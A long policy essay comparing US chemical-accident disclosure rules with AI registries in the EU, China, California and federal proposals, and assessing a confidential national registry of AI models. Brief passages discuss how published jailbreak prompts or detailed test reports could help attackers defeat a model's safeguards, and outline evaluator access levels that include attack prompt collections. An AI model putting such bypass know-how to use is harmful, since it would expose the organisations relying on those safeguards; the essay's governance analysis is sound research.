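EPA counted 55 federal reading rooms when the system was set up. The agencies had intended to open one in nearly every state. EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)*, last updated in November 2025, lists no rooms in 13 states, including Minnesota and Oregon. Many rooms require visitors to make an appointment several days ahead so that staff can have the pages printed and delivered.

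### The evidence in 2000

Congress had asked for two assessments before the government wrote its rules, one of the danger of posting the scenarios and one of the benefits of disclosure. Neither quantified its conclusion. The agencies said they did not have enough data to estimate how many deaths each approach might prevent or cause.

EPA's evidence for disclosure came mainly from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of factories' routine emissions. Factories that journalists had labelled the "worst polluters" later cut their emissions significantly more than others did. Critics attributed the cuts to regulation and economics, and objected to comparing large emitters with small ones. EPA replied that bad publicity was associated with larger cuts even among factories with fairly low emissions. This partly answers the objection, but a factory that makes the news after an unusually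 bad year would probably improve anyway. Routine emissions are also easier to track than rare accidents. The comparison makes it plausible that publicity improves safety, but does not establish how much publishing the accident scenarios would help.

There was more direct evidence that obstacles discourage people from using hazard data. Local committees already held inventories of the chemicals at nearby plants, but few people asked for them. Many did not know the inventories existed, and those who did had to find the right committee and then make sense of the figures. The restriction was aimed at terrorists, but it also kept information from people who plan evacuations. Emergency planners reported that some of them had not requested scenarios they were entitled to have because they feared prosecution.

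The Department of Justice argued for restriction in its *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000). It said that someone planning a mass-casualty attack would want to know the population at risk and the distance a chemical could travel. Nobody else had compiled data that was as complete or as easy to compare, although a skilled person could calculate similar figures from public sources and some organisations had published less accurate databases. The department also thought that a reading room would deter some criminals because they avoid showing identification.

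The assessment cited chemical releases during the war in Bosnia and two recent US plots that police had foiled as evidence that such attacks were possible. Critics noted that the American plotters had personal knowledge of the plants they targeted. The plots were evidence that people wanted to cause chemical releases, but not that a public database would have helped them. One critic pointed out that accidents had caused deaths and evacuations, while no terrorist attack on a US plant had succeeded. Another said that baseball schedules and stadium capacities would be just as useful to a terrorist. The agencies answered that a chemical plant, unlike a stadium, can be used as a weapon. They also argued that publication would increase the danger immediately, while any safety improvements would take time.

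### From the website to the 2024 rule

In 2000 the rest of each plan was still on EPA's website. By 2009 it was "available on request", according to EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms*. The agency probably removed it because of the attacks of September 11, 2001, though the 1999 law did not require this. ISHN's *EPA wants to revise risk management plans* reported that EPA also proposed deleting the worst-case details from the plans' executive summaries, which the law had left public. The rules on the less sensitive data later changed with each administration.

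In 2017, EPA required plants to answer information requests from any member of the public within 45 days. Plants had to disclose the names of their chemicals, safety data sheets, past accidents and emergency arrangements, but not the scenarios. EPA withdrew this requirement in 2019, arguing that the 2017 rule had "underweighted security concerns". Its main evidence was the Justice Department's assessment, by then 19 years old. EPA argued that pieces of information that are harmless separately can reveal a plant's weaknesses when combined.

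As a compromise, the 2024 rule would again require plants to answer requests, but only from people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles. EPA chose six miles because 90% of the worst-case distances for toxic chemicals fell within it. That limit excludes some people whom the largest releases could harm. A vulnerable zone calculated for each plant, as the reading rooms use, fits the danger better than a single radius. Plants would have to keep a record of each requester for five years. They had three years from the rule's effective date to comply, according to EPA, so residents could not rely on it before 2027.

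Alongside the rule, EPA opened an online tool that let anyone map the plants and see most of their data, but not the scenarios. According to the consultancy Primatech, the agency had argued that reading rooms and local committees were not realistic ways for the public to get information, and that people near many plants should not have to ask each one. Part of the problem was that some committees were inactive. In a 2023 survey, 2,554 were active and about 1,236 were inactive or of unknown status.

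### The tool's removal and the position in 2026

The new administration announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider the 2024 rule, and EPA took the tool offline in April. Fire & Safety Journal Americas' *US fire and explosion safety rules face rollback under Trump EPA* relays a report that the agency cited national security and moved the data to a reading room at one of its offices. EDGI (2026), a group that monitors federal environmental data, objected that EPA had not substantiated the security concern.

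On February 24, 2026, EPA proposed ending plants' duty to answer their neighbours' requests for information and relying on the online tool instead. The tool would return without its map, and people could search only by county or by a plant's name. *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, from the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, links these changes to longstanding industry concerns about site security. EPA also asked for views on shutting the tool permanently. The agency stopped taking comments on May 11, and the tool was still offline on July 22, according to EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information*. The 2024 rule appears to remain law while the agency decides.

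The proposed search limits would do little to stop someone from copying the data. The United States has about 3,100 counties, so a script that searched one county every second would collect the whole database in under an hour unless EPA set a rate limit. Losing the map would cause more trouble for a resident near a county line, who might search only their own county and miss a plant a mile away in the next one.

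In April 2026, while the tool was still offline, EPA released the full database, except for the scenarios, through its public website for information requests. The environmental law group Earthjustice used it to prepare its comments on the proposal. An attacker with basic computing skills could make a map from the same file. Closing the tool had mainly inconvenienced people who wanted to check on one or two plants and would not think of downloading a national database.

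### Whether published data has led to an attack

No attack on a US chemical plant appears to have been traced to risk management plans. In its 2026 proposal, EPA said it knew of no new data linking publishing this information to crime or deliberate releases. It cited a 2021 study in which Matteo Iaiani and colleagues collected 84 documented incidents in the chemical and petrochemical industries. They found no terrorist event at a North American processing site since the 1970s, excluding pipelines and transport.

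The lack of attacks is reasonable evidence that publishing the less sensitive data is safe, because that data was online for a time around 2000 and again in 2024 and 2025. It is weaker evidence about the scenarios, which the public has never been able to search nationally. The restriction may have prevented attacks, or it may never have been needed. The 1,000 or so owners who chose to release their own scenarios provide a small test, and nobody seems to have linked an attack to those either. But owners with the most alarming scenarios may have been the least willing to publish.

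### Access for people near a hazard

The scenario rules are a closer precedent for AI deployments than the WHOIS redaction, because they protect facilities rather than individuals' privacy. They restrict comparison across many plants while leaving each record open to the people it concerns. A deployment registry could similarly let a household that shows a water bill read the full record of every AI system Marrow Bay Water uses, while letting a stranger look up only a few operators a month.

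Two differences limit the comparison. Everyone can see that a chemical plant exists, so EPA could publish plants' names and withhold only the accident scenarios. For AI deployments, even a list of operators' names can be sensitive. Deciding who counts as a neighbour is also harder, because a bank's AI fraud desk affects customers wherever they live, whereas a chlorine cloud has a calculable reach. The registry could treat account holders as neighbours, but an attacker could open an account much more easily than move near a plant.

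The reading rooms also require people to appear in person, which is a serious obstacle for someone planning an attack from abroad. An online registry would need verified logins to come close to that protection, and a criminal can use a stolen login from anywhere. Keeping the most sensitive fields on paper would avoid this problem, but the contractor with an odd repair order from D-20417 could not wait several days for an appointment.

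## What the European Union, China and the United States publish about AI systems

The chemical accident rules let strangers see a few records and neighbours see more, but laws on AI records mostly distinguish only between the public and the authorities. The European Union plans a searchable public database with a closed section. China posts short lists drawn from much longer filings, and California requires developers to publish safety documents on their own websites. Lawmakers didn't design any of these to list everyone who uses a particular model.

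### The EU database of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk mainly by their use. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include hiring, education, access to essential services, policing and border control. The provider, usually the company that sells the system under its own name, must register a high-risk system before putting it on the market. Organisations that use the system, which the Act calls deployers, must register only if they are public bodies or act for one, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

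Suppose a company called Pell Software builds an applicant-ranking tool on Meridian 3 and sells it to 500 employers, 40 of them public bodies. Pell would file one record for the tool, and each public body would file a short record linked to it. The other 460 employers would file nothing.

The table follows the field list in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*. The last column covers systems used for policing, migration and border control, and follows Article 49 as published on ai-act-law.eu.

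| Field | Ordinary record | Record in the closed section |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's name, address and contact details | Public | Filed but hidden |
| Trade name and intended purpose | Public | Filed but hidden |
| Data the system uses and how it works, in brief | Public | Not filed |
| Whether it is on sale or in use, and in which countries | Public | Filed but hidden |
| Safety certificate, where the system needs one | Public | Not filed |
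| Instructions for use | Public | Not filed |
| Public body using the system | Public | Filed but hidden |
| Summaries of its rights and data protection assessments | Public | Not filed |

Annex VIII has no field for the underlying model. It has a field for describing the "components and functions supported through this AI system", but it is unclear whether this includes the model. Pell could name Meridian 3 there, say only that the system uses a language model, or not mention the model at all.

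The search rules are much less restrictive. The public part must be easy to navigate and machine-readable, according to the European Commission's *Article 71*. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71*, suggests keyword search for the general public. Nothing in these provisions requires a login or a limit on queries, and machine-readable records are easy to copy in bulk. The EU is therefore planning to give everyone roughly the kinds of search that WHOIS users had in 1985.

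The EU database may also repeat the WHOIS mistake of publishing individuals' contact details. It must hold the names and contact details of the people responsible for registering each system, and Article 71 opens ordinary records to the public without exempting those details. Asking for role addresses instead of individual employees' addresses would avoid most of the resulting spam.

Marrow Bay Water would probably not appear in the database. AI systems that serve as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity go into national registers instead, and the Act does not require those to be public. A 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude systems that only improve efficiency or automate work, unless their failure would endanger people or property. A tool that issues repair orders for pumps may or may not meet the new definition. If it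 doesn't, Marrow Bay's system may not be high-risk, and its supplier may not have to register it anywhere.

### A duty to register before the database exists

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes to the Act. *A view from Brussels*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that one change would end the registration of systems that have a use on the high-risk list but that their providers consider harmless enough to be exempt. Civil society groups and some legislators saw a loophole, because a provider could then exempt its own product without the public knowing.

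Parliament and the member states kept the duty, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported, but shortened the form. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect in late July. Providers of exempted systems must still state which legal condition for exemption they rely on, but they no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where they sell the system. National authorities can ask for the full assessment. A journalist can see that Pell claims an exemption but has much less information for judging whether the claim is sound.

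The amendment also postponed the main rules for systems on the high-risk list from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. It did not postpone the registration article, so the duty to register formally applied from August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*. But the postponed rules include the one that defines which systems are high-risk, so a provider could reasonably argue that it has nothing to register until December 2027.

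It would also have nowhere to register. Henning (2026) reported in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that the Commission will not open the database until the second half of 2027. Even then the database will have gaps, because a company that sold at least one unit of a system before the rules apply can generally keep selling that system without new obligations until it significantly changes the design.

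A prototype of the EU's database of high-risk AI systems is already online. Its home page, the European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, describes it as the official database but also labels it "POC", for proof of concept. The entries are evidently test data. The European Commission's *Providers* page includes companies called High Risk Test CY and Pending AI Solutions, and one gives Google's home page as its website.

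The prototype still shows what people could search for. Visitors can search and filter the 23 systems in the European Commission's *High-risk AI systems* list, which gives each system's provider, status, area of use and input data. The Commission's separate *Deployments* list has 22 entries. The first 15 include six bodies using a product called VisionAI 3000, among them the city of Vienna and a border agency in Stockholm. A visitor can therefore find a product's registered users quite easily.

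Finding out who uses a model is harder. One test record, the European Commission's *AI_BIAS*, describes a recruitment tool and names "Grok 4.5 model" under components and functions, but only because whoever filled in the form chose to include it. A search for Grok would miss any system whose provider had left out the model's name, and the visitor could not tell how many were missing.

### The closed section for police, migration and border uses

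Only the Commission and the national authorities that supervise these systems may view the closed section. Whether a system's record goes there depends on what the system is used for, regardless of who uses it. If a police force bought Pell's hiring tool, the tool's record would be public, but the record for software that the same force used to assess suspects would be hidden.

During the negotiations over the Act, EU governments sought exceptions for the police, arguing that sensitive operational data had to stay confidential. A list of which force uses which tool could help suspects work out what the police can detect. It might also show hostile states which suppliers to hack.

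Civil liberties groups objected that the exception hides the uses in which the state has the most power over people. Someone refused asylum after an automated risk assessment may not know the system exists, so neither they nor their lawyer can ask whether it is accurate. Journalists and researchers cannot compare countries or notice that a product withdrawn in one is still in use in another. *Annex II*, by Statewatch, a group that monitors policing and borders in Europe, marks the fields that authorities covered by the exception can leave blank.

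The governments' argument is stronger for some fields than for others. Linking a named police force to a named product might reveal operational information. Disclosing that a company sells an asylum risk assessment tool somewhere in the EU reveals much less, and the company may well advertise it. The Act could have made the provider's record public and kept only the deployer's confidential.

Confidentiality is an even weaker reason for leaving the rights assessments out of the database altogether, since the public could not have read them in its closed section. Leaving them out does limit the damage if someone breaks into that section, but a supervisor who opens a record sees no summary of the system's effects on people's rights and has to get one separately.

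The Act gives an affected person no procedure for asking to see a record in the closed section. There is no equivalent of the chemical reading rooms, or even of the request form for hidden WHOIS data. Supervisors can investigate on the public's behalf, but outsiders cannot check which systems the supervisors have examined.

### The EU list of systemic-risk models

The AI Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, which companies use to build many different products. It presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission must publish and update a list of these models while protecting trade secrets, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*.

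No list of models with systemic risk appears to be public yet. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, was still working out for itself which models qualified. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) treats two OpenAI models, Luna and Sol, as carrying systemic risk because of their size and abilities. The Lab was checking the training-data summaries that developers must publish for every general-purpose model. It assessed 39 and found another 20 missing. Among Chinese developers, it could find a summary only from MiniMax.

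The Commission knows more than it publishes. Since August 2025 its AI Office has received information from developers and privately discussed their safety practices with them. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to demand documents, test models and impose fines, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A published list would show outsiders which models the EU considers most dangerous, but not who uses them.

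### China's short lists and long filings

China has the most experience publishing records like these. Since March 2022, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has required companies to file recommendation algorithms used in services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Companies must file within ten working days of launch. The regulator published its first list, of 30 algorithms, in August 2022.

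One entry in that list covers Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. It lists the algorithm's name and type, the company, the app and a filing number. A short description explains that the algorithm estimates what users like from their clicks, comments, likes and dislikes. The entry does not include the weight given to each signal. The company wrote the description as part of its filing, and the regulator accepted it.

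The regulator added a list for AI-generated media in 2023 and one for generative AI services in April 2024. The generative AI list is the closest of these to a list of frontier models. It began with 117 services and had grown to 302 by the end of 2024. Baidu's entry contains little more than the name of its chatbot (ERNIE Bot), the name of the company (Beijing Baidu Netcom), and where and when the filing was completed (Beijing, August 2023).

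The unpublished filing is far longer. A company offering a generative AI service submits a safety assessment, its user agreement, the rules its staff follow when labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. A 2024 technical standard called for at least 10,000 keywords and 2,000 questions, and for companies to check samples of their training data by hand. Keeping the keywords secret makes the filter harder to get around, and it also hides from users exactly what the government wants suppressed.

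China does better than the EU at connecting products with models. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model registers the app with a local office of the regulator, a simpler process than a full filing. By the end of 2024, local offices had registered 105 such apps and features. In an April 2024 notice, the regulator also told companies to display the name and filing number of the model they use, either prominently in the app or on its product page.

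A user who opens the app can therefore see which model it runs on. Finding all the apps that run on a model takes more work, because the national list has no such search. But companies must display the filing number, so someone could search the web for it and collect the pages where it appears. The same workaround would be possible with a registry that required public identifiers but blocked searches by model.

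The results would still be incomplete, because some apps have no indexed web page and some companies ignore the display rule. The rules on generative AI also cover only services offered to the public, so a Chinese water company that used a model internally to issue repair orders would not have to file or display anything.

### Safety documents in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers who have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law addresses catastrophic risk, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills more than 50 people. It requires developers to publish two kinds of document.

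One is a safety framework, which explains how a large developer assesses and limits these risks. The developer must review it every year and publish and explain any major change within 30 days. The other is a transparency report for each new frontier model, giving the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

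If Orrin Labs were large enough, an outsider could read a report on what the company intended Meridian 3 to do and how it had tested the model for dangerous abilities. The report would not mention Marrow Bay Water, Pell or any other customer. Developers publish these documents on their own sites, so anyone comparing them has to find each one separately.

Developers may redact the documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 does not require them to routinely file that version with the state.

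Outsiders find it hard to check redactions when the permitted grounds are broad. Khan (2026) makes this point in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* about a federal law that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, which would allow similar redactions. Khan calls the permitted categories "broad enough to absorb almost anything". The proposal's annual audit would check whether a company followed its own framework, but not whether it had removed too much from its report. Khan suggests fixing the required fields in advance, giving a regulator the unredacted report in confidence and naming someone to settle disputes. SB 53 is stricter than OpenAI's proposal in requiring developers to explain redactions, but the developer still makes the initial decision alone.

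Other information goes only to the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents, including injuries caused by a loss of control over a model, to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using models internally, normally every three months. These reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary.

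California collects regular information on only one kind of deployment, internal use, and the public cannot see that information. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, since an incident report could describe an unfixed weakness, and companies may write more candidly if competitors cannot read their reports. But a customer who depends on the model may need the warning more than anyone, and an anonymised summary a year later comes too late to help them.

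New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state revised it to follow California's law closely, including the safety framework and the option to redact. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. The state's registration portal covers only developers. Illinois has a similar bill, SB 315. OpenAI's proposal would make the states' common approach federal law, then override the state versions.

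### Federal review of frontier models

The US government began reviewing frontier models more closely in 2026, after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. A presidential order on June 2 called for a voluntary framework for developers and stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them.

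OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, on June 26, but at the government's request gave it only to a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it shared with the government. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the government reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it.

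The Center, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that these steps amount to licensing that no law authorizes. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to the secrecy. Without published rules, outsiders can't tell whether the government treats companies equally, or whether it could choose a political ally as a "trusted partner" and refuse a rival. The Center presents this danger as hypothetical and gives no example. Several senators have asked the administration for details of the framework.

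For about two weeks in the summer, the government knew which organisations had early access to GPT-5.6. That is the closest any of these American arrangements has come to a list of a frontier model's users. The list covered only a limited preview, and the public learned that it existed because OpenAI mentioned it.

The US government also tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Developers take part voluntarily before release. The centre has published some results, including a 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but the tests measure what a model can do and don't record where it has been deployed. OpenAI's proposal would make the tests compulsory, though the centre could not stop a release.

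### Finding every deployment of Meridian 3

If someone published a way around Meridian 3's safeguards, an outsider could not use the public records of any of these jurisdictions to find every organisation at risk.

| Record | What it lists | How the model appears | Deployments it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk database, once open | Systems for sale and the public bodies using them | Only if the provider mentions it | Most private users, hidden police and border uses, infrastructure, lower-risk uses |
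| EU systemic-risk list, once published | Models | By name | All |
| Chinese lists and app notices | Models, algorithms and public-facing apps | By name and filing number | Internal uses and apps that ignore the rules |
| California's safety documents | Models and developers' safety practices | By name | All customers |
| US federal review | No public list | In company announcements and press reports | All |

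The EU database would be most useful for finding public bodies. In the Pell example, if Pell had named the model, a search for Meridian 3 would find the hiring tool and then the 40 public bodies that use it, provided they had registered. Those bodies are 8% of the tool's 500 users. If Pell had not named the model, the search would find neither the tool nor its users. A compulsory model field would fix that, but the search would still miss the other 460 users.

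The missing 92% is partly deliberate. The EU decided to hold public bodies to a higher standard of openness, and registering every private employer would create far more paperwork. This choice also hides most private companies' use of AI from job applicants and criminals alike.

European supervisors would not have a complete list either. The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems that a model developer, or another company in its group, builds on the developer's model. National authorities supervise most of the rest. If Orrin Labs sold its own chatbot and Pell sold a hiring tool, both based on Meridian 3, different authorities could be responsible for them. Neither authority would necessarily know about a private company using Meridian 3 for something the Act does not class as high-risk.

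The developer knows its paying customers but may not be able to provide a complete list. Orrin Labs may know only that Pell buys access, not which employers bought the tool from Pell. If Orrin Labs had released Meridian 3 for anyone to download, it would not know who was running it. A law could require companies at each step to report their customers, but none of these laws does.

### Whether anyone has abused these records

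No attack, fraud or harassment campaign appears to have been traced to any of these records. For most of them, this is very weak evidence of safety, because the EU database holds only test data, California's law is less than a year old, and New York's has not taken effect.

China's lists are the best test because the earliest has been public for more than four years. But they mostly contain products that companies advertise to millions of people, so they are weak evidence about publishing obscure deployments like Marrow Bay's.

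Abuse might also go unnoticed. Someone who picked a target from a public list would have no reason to say so, and the victim could seldom tell. California's incident reports might describe such a case, but the public will see only the anonymised summary. Regulators could learn more by logging bulk downloads and planting fictitious entries, as the spam researchers did with WHOIS. The EU still has time to build both measures into its database before the database opens in 2027.

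## The proposal for a confidential national registry of AI models

AI laws in Europe, China and the United States make some information public and reserve some for officials. One detailed plan for a registry of AI models would reserve nearly all of it for officials. The plan began with a short commentary in July 2023 by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly. Hadfield had been an independent policy adviser to OpenAI since 2018.

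Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, complained that officials knew only what AI companies chose to tell them. They proposed three steps:

1. Each government would set a threshold of size and ability, slightly above GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.
2. Developers of models above the threshold would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities. The model itself and its training files would stay with the company.
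3. Deploying an unregistered model, or using its services, would become unlawful.

The third step would apply to customers as well as developers. If Orrin Labs had not registered Meridian 3, Marrow Bay Water would break the law by using it to issue repair orders. A developer that filed a deceptive or inadequate description would at least lose its registration, which would take the model off the market. Hadfield and her co-authors did not want registration to carry other substantive requirements for the time being, but an office that can remove a model from the register has a power close to that of a licensing authority.

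They called their plan "critically different" from the EU's draft AI Act, which would have required developers to put details of such models in a public database. (The adopted Act uses its public database for high-risk systems instead.) The reason they gave for confidentiality was that protecting some business details would encourage innovation. They mentioned hackers only as a reason to secure the registry.

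### What developers would file

In 2024, McKernon and colleagues, with Hadfield among them, turned the idea into a full design. As an example of suitable thresholds, they would include a model if it met any one of these conditions:

- Its training used at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations.
- Its training data came to at least 10<sup>14</sup> tokens, which are small pieces of text or other data.
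- It uses at least 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while it runs.
- Its training used at least 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and it either learned mainly from data on a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or had proved able to make such work easier.

Fixed thresholds go out of date. McKernon and colleagues cited estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability was halving every eight or nine months. At nine months per halving, a model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations in September 2024 would need about 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> in December 2026, and would no longer meet the first condition. They accepted that governments would have to keep revising the thresholds.

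Developers would give their legal name and contact details, the model's size and the computing power used to train it. They would also explain in a few sentences what the model is for and describe how they protect it from theft. On other subjects the design limits what they must file:

| Subject | What the developer would file | What it would not have to file |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Amount and kinds of data | Sources and copyright status |
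| Architecture | General type, kinds of layer and main innovations | Exact configuration |
| Hardware | Total computing capacity and any cloud provider | Locations and detailed inventories |
| Tests | Methods and results of tests it has run | Results of any particular test |
| Monitoring after release | What it tracks and what triggers a response | The monitoring data |
| Customers | Nothing | Major clients, which are on a list of optional fields |

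Therefore, even officials with full access would probably not learn that Marrow Bay Water used Meridian 3. They could ban the use of unregistered models but would have no list of users to check.

Developers would review their entries twice a year. A new version would need a full filing only if it exceeded the most capable model in its family by a wide margin, perhaps 20%. If Orrin Labs had trained Meridian 3 with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a similar version trained with 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> would need only a name, while one trained with 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> would need a full filing.

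Companies would register models before public release, so a model used only internally would not appear. McKernon and colleagues acknowledged that models could do harm before release, but thought earlier registration would burden companies and produce less reliable filings. That gap looks more serious now. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught recent incidents, such as one involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, because they arose much earlier in development.

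### Why only officials would have access

McKernon and colleagues would let only approved government staff read the filings. They list several kinds of information that could be hazardous in public:

- **Hardware locations and the names of people with access to the model or its training data.** Saboteurs or thieves could target them.
- **Details of the model**, such as its size, algorithms and training. Rivals could copy them, or rush to catch up and neglect safety.
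- **Results of ability and risk tests, and surveys of alternative uses.** Criminals could learn what the model can help them do or how to get around its safeguards.

The first danger is real but hardly applies to this registry, because its design does not require developers to file locations or those names. The third is a better reason for secrecy, at least for detailed results. A test report that identifies the prompts that defeated Meridian 3's safeguards would immediately help an attacker. A summary is less dangerous, and California already requires large developers to publish one.

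Hazard is not a convincing reason to keep much of the rest of the record confidential. McKernon and colleagues describe basic company information as generally low-risk and mostly public already. Several of the registries they cite from other industries withhold some fields rather than the whole record. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes which drugs it has approved but withholds proprietary details. The EU's chemicals register publishes how a substance is classified and labelled, but not its full composition. Of their examples, only an international database of nuclear material is almost entirely closed to the public.

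Keeping a registry confidential does not protect it from theft. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected 22.1 million records. The best protection is not to collect the information, and their advice on hardware follows that principle.

### Checking whether a model is registered

Members of the public could use the registry only through a portal that checks whether a particular developer has registered a particular model. For example, Marrow Bay Water could enter "Orrin Labs" and "Meridian 3" and get a yes or no. Customers would need this check because McKernon and colleagues also propose fining organisations that use a qualifying model its developer has not registered.

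The portal is an exact lookup that returns a single fact. WHOIS offered much broader searches for years before its operators withdrew them, but this registry would exclude them from the start. Because the restricted fields would never have been public, nobody could have copied them into an archive like the ones that still sell registrants' old addresses. But it would also be hard to tell what the public was missing. Lu and colleagues could count the research papers that had relied on WHOIS fields before registrars hid them, but there would be no such papers to count for fields that had never been public.

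A "no" from the portal could mean either that Orrin Labs broke the law by not registering Meridian 3 or that the model falls below every threshold and doesn't need to be registered. McKernon and colleagues expect large customers to get a guarantee from the developer, but a small customer may not have the bargaining power to get one. The registry could remove the ambiguity by also recording models that developers claim are exempt.

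A customer also has to know which model to look up. An employer that buys Pell Software's hiring tool may not know that it runs on Meridian 3. McKernon and colleagues suggest that developers could display a registration number or certificate in their products, which would help the employer if Pell passed it on.

Their chapter on enforcement describes the public part differently, recommending a "publicly available and easily searchable database of registered models", each with its own identifier. This could mean the same portal, searchable only by typing in a name, or a list that anyone can browse or search by keyword. A list would fit their comparison with the FDA's searchable database of approved drugs, but the portal would fit their later statement that the registration check is the "sole exception" to confidentiality. Both statements could be true if the list held only developers, model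 names and identifiers.

The choice between a list and a portal searched by name hardly matters for well-known models, but it could matter for others, such as unreleased ones. Developers must register models before release, so a list might reveal Meridian 4 before Orrin Labs announced it. A portal would reveal it only to someone who guessed the name, though this name would not be hard to guess. Hiding entries until release would prevent early disclosure with either option.

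The other group is specialised models, which qualify at a thousandth of the usual computing power if they involve a dangerous subject. Anyone who saw a small, obscure model on the list could infer that it probably met this condition. A person looking for help with a biological weapon could find such a model by browsing the list, but could find it through the portal only if they already knew its name.

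### Less public scrutiny as an advantage

McKernon and colleagues argue that a private registry would be quicker to set up because it would face less public scrutiny, avoid legal disputes over what the government may publish, and meet less resistance from AI companies. They may mean the first point only as a practical observation about speed. But advocates of openness want public records because they allow scrutiny, and a private registry would shield its own staff from it as well as the developers. For example, outsiders would have no way to find out if officials left the filings unread.

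Critics made a similar objection in 2026 about private assessments of AI companies. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to carry out one at OpenAI but wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that such work "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency".

A dispute over one of Anthropic's reports strengthens the objection. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which the company was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators, and suggested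 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public learned of the difference because someone outside the company could read both versions and was free to discuss them. Under the 2024 design, only officials would be in that position.

The registry's proponents have a partial reply. Hadfield and colleagues called sharing some information with the public "an important goal" that might justify new policies later, and the 2024 design recommends confidentiality only "initially". They would probably argue that officials needed basic information urgently and that a fight over publication could have left them with none. That argument was reasonable in 2023, when US developers had few disclosure duties, but it is weaker now that California requires developers to publish safety documents.

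Neither proposal sets a date or a test for opening the records. Temporary restrictions can last a long time. ICANN introduced the redaction of WHOIS data in a Temporary Specification, and the redaction has remained in place since.

Hadfield and colleagues also wrote that it was "not democratically legitimate" for companies alone to have full information about these models. Giving officials the same information would partly address that complaint, but voters would still have to trust the officials.

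### Access levels for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators could give the public an independent account of restricted information. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for them to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define this in detail. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels of access, each including everything in the level before it.

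| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Question it before release, including a version without training to refuse harmful requests | Retrain it on the evaluators' own data and see the probabilities behind its word choices | Inspect and change its internal workings |
| Information | Outline of training data, the model's standing instructions, and its safeguards | Settings used in deployment and methods of the company's own tests | Full test reports, filter thresholds and collections of prompts used to attack the model |
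| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Cases where release depends on the results |

The levels can be mixed, so a company worried about its trade secrets might let evaluators work deeply with the model but tell them little about its training data. Time matters as much as depth, because an evaluator with a week can find obvious weaknesses but has little time to design new tests. Some evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think companies could already provide AL2, but no outside evaluator appeared to have tried AL3's deepest access on a model whose developer kept it private.

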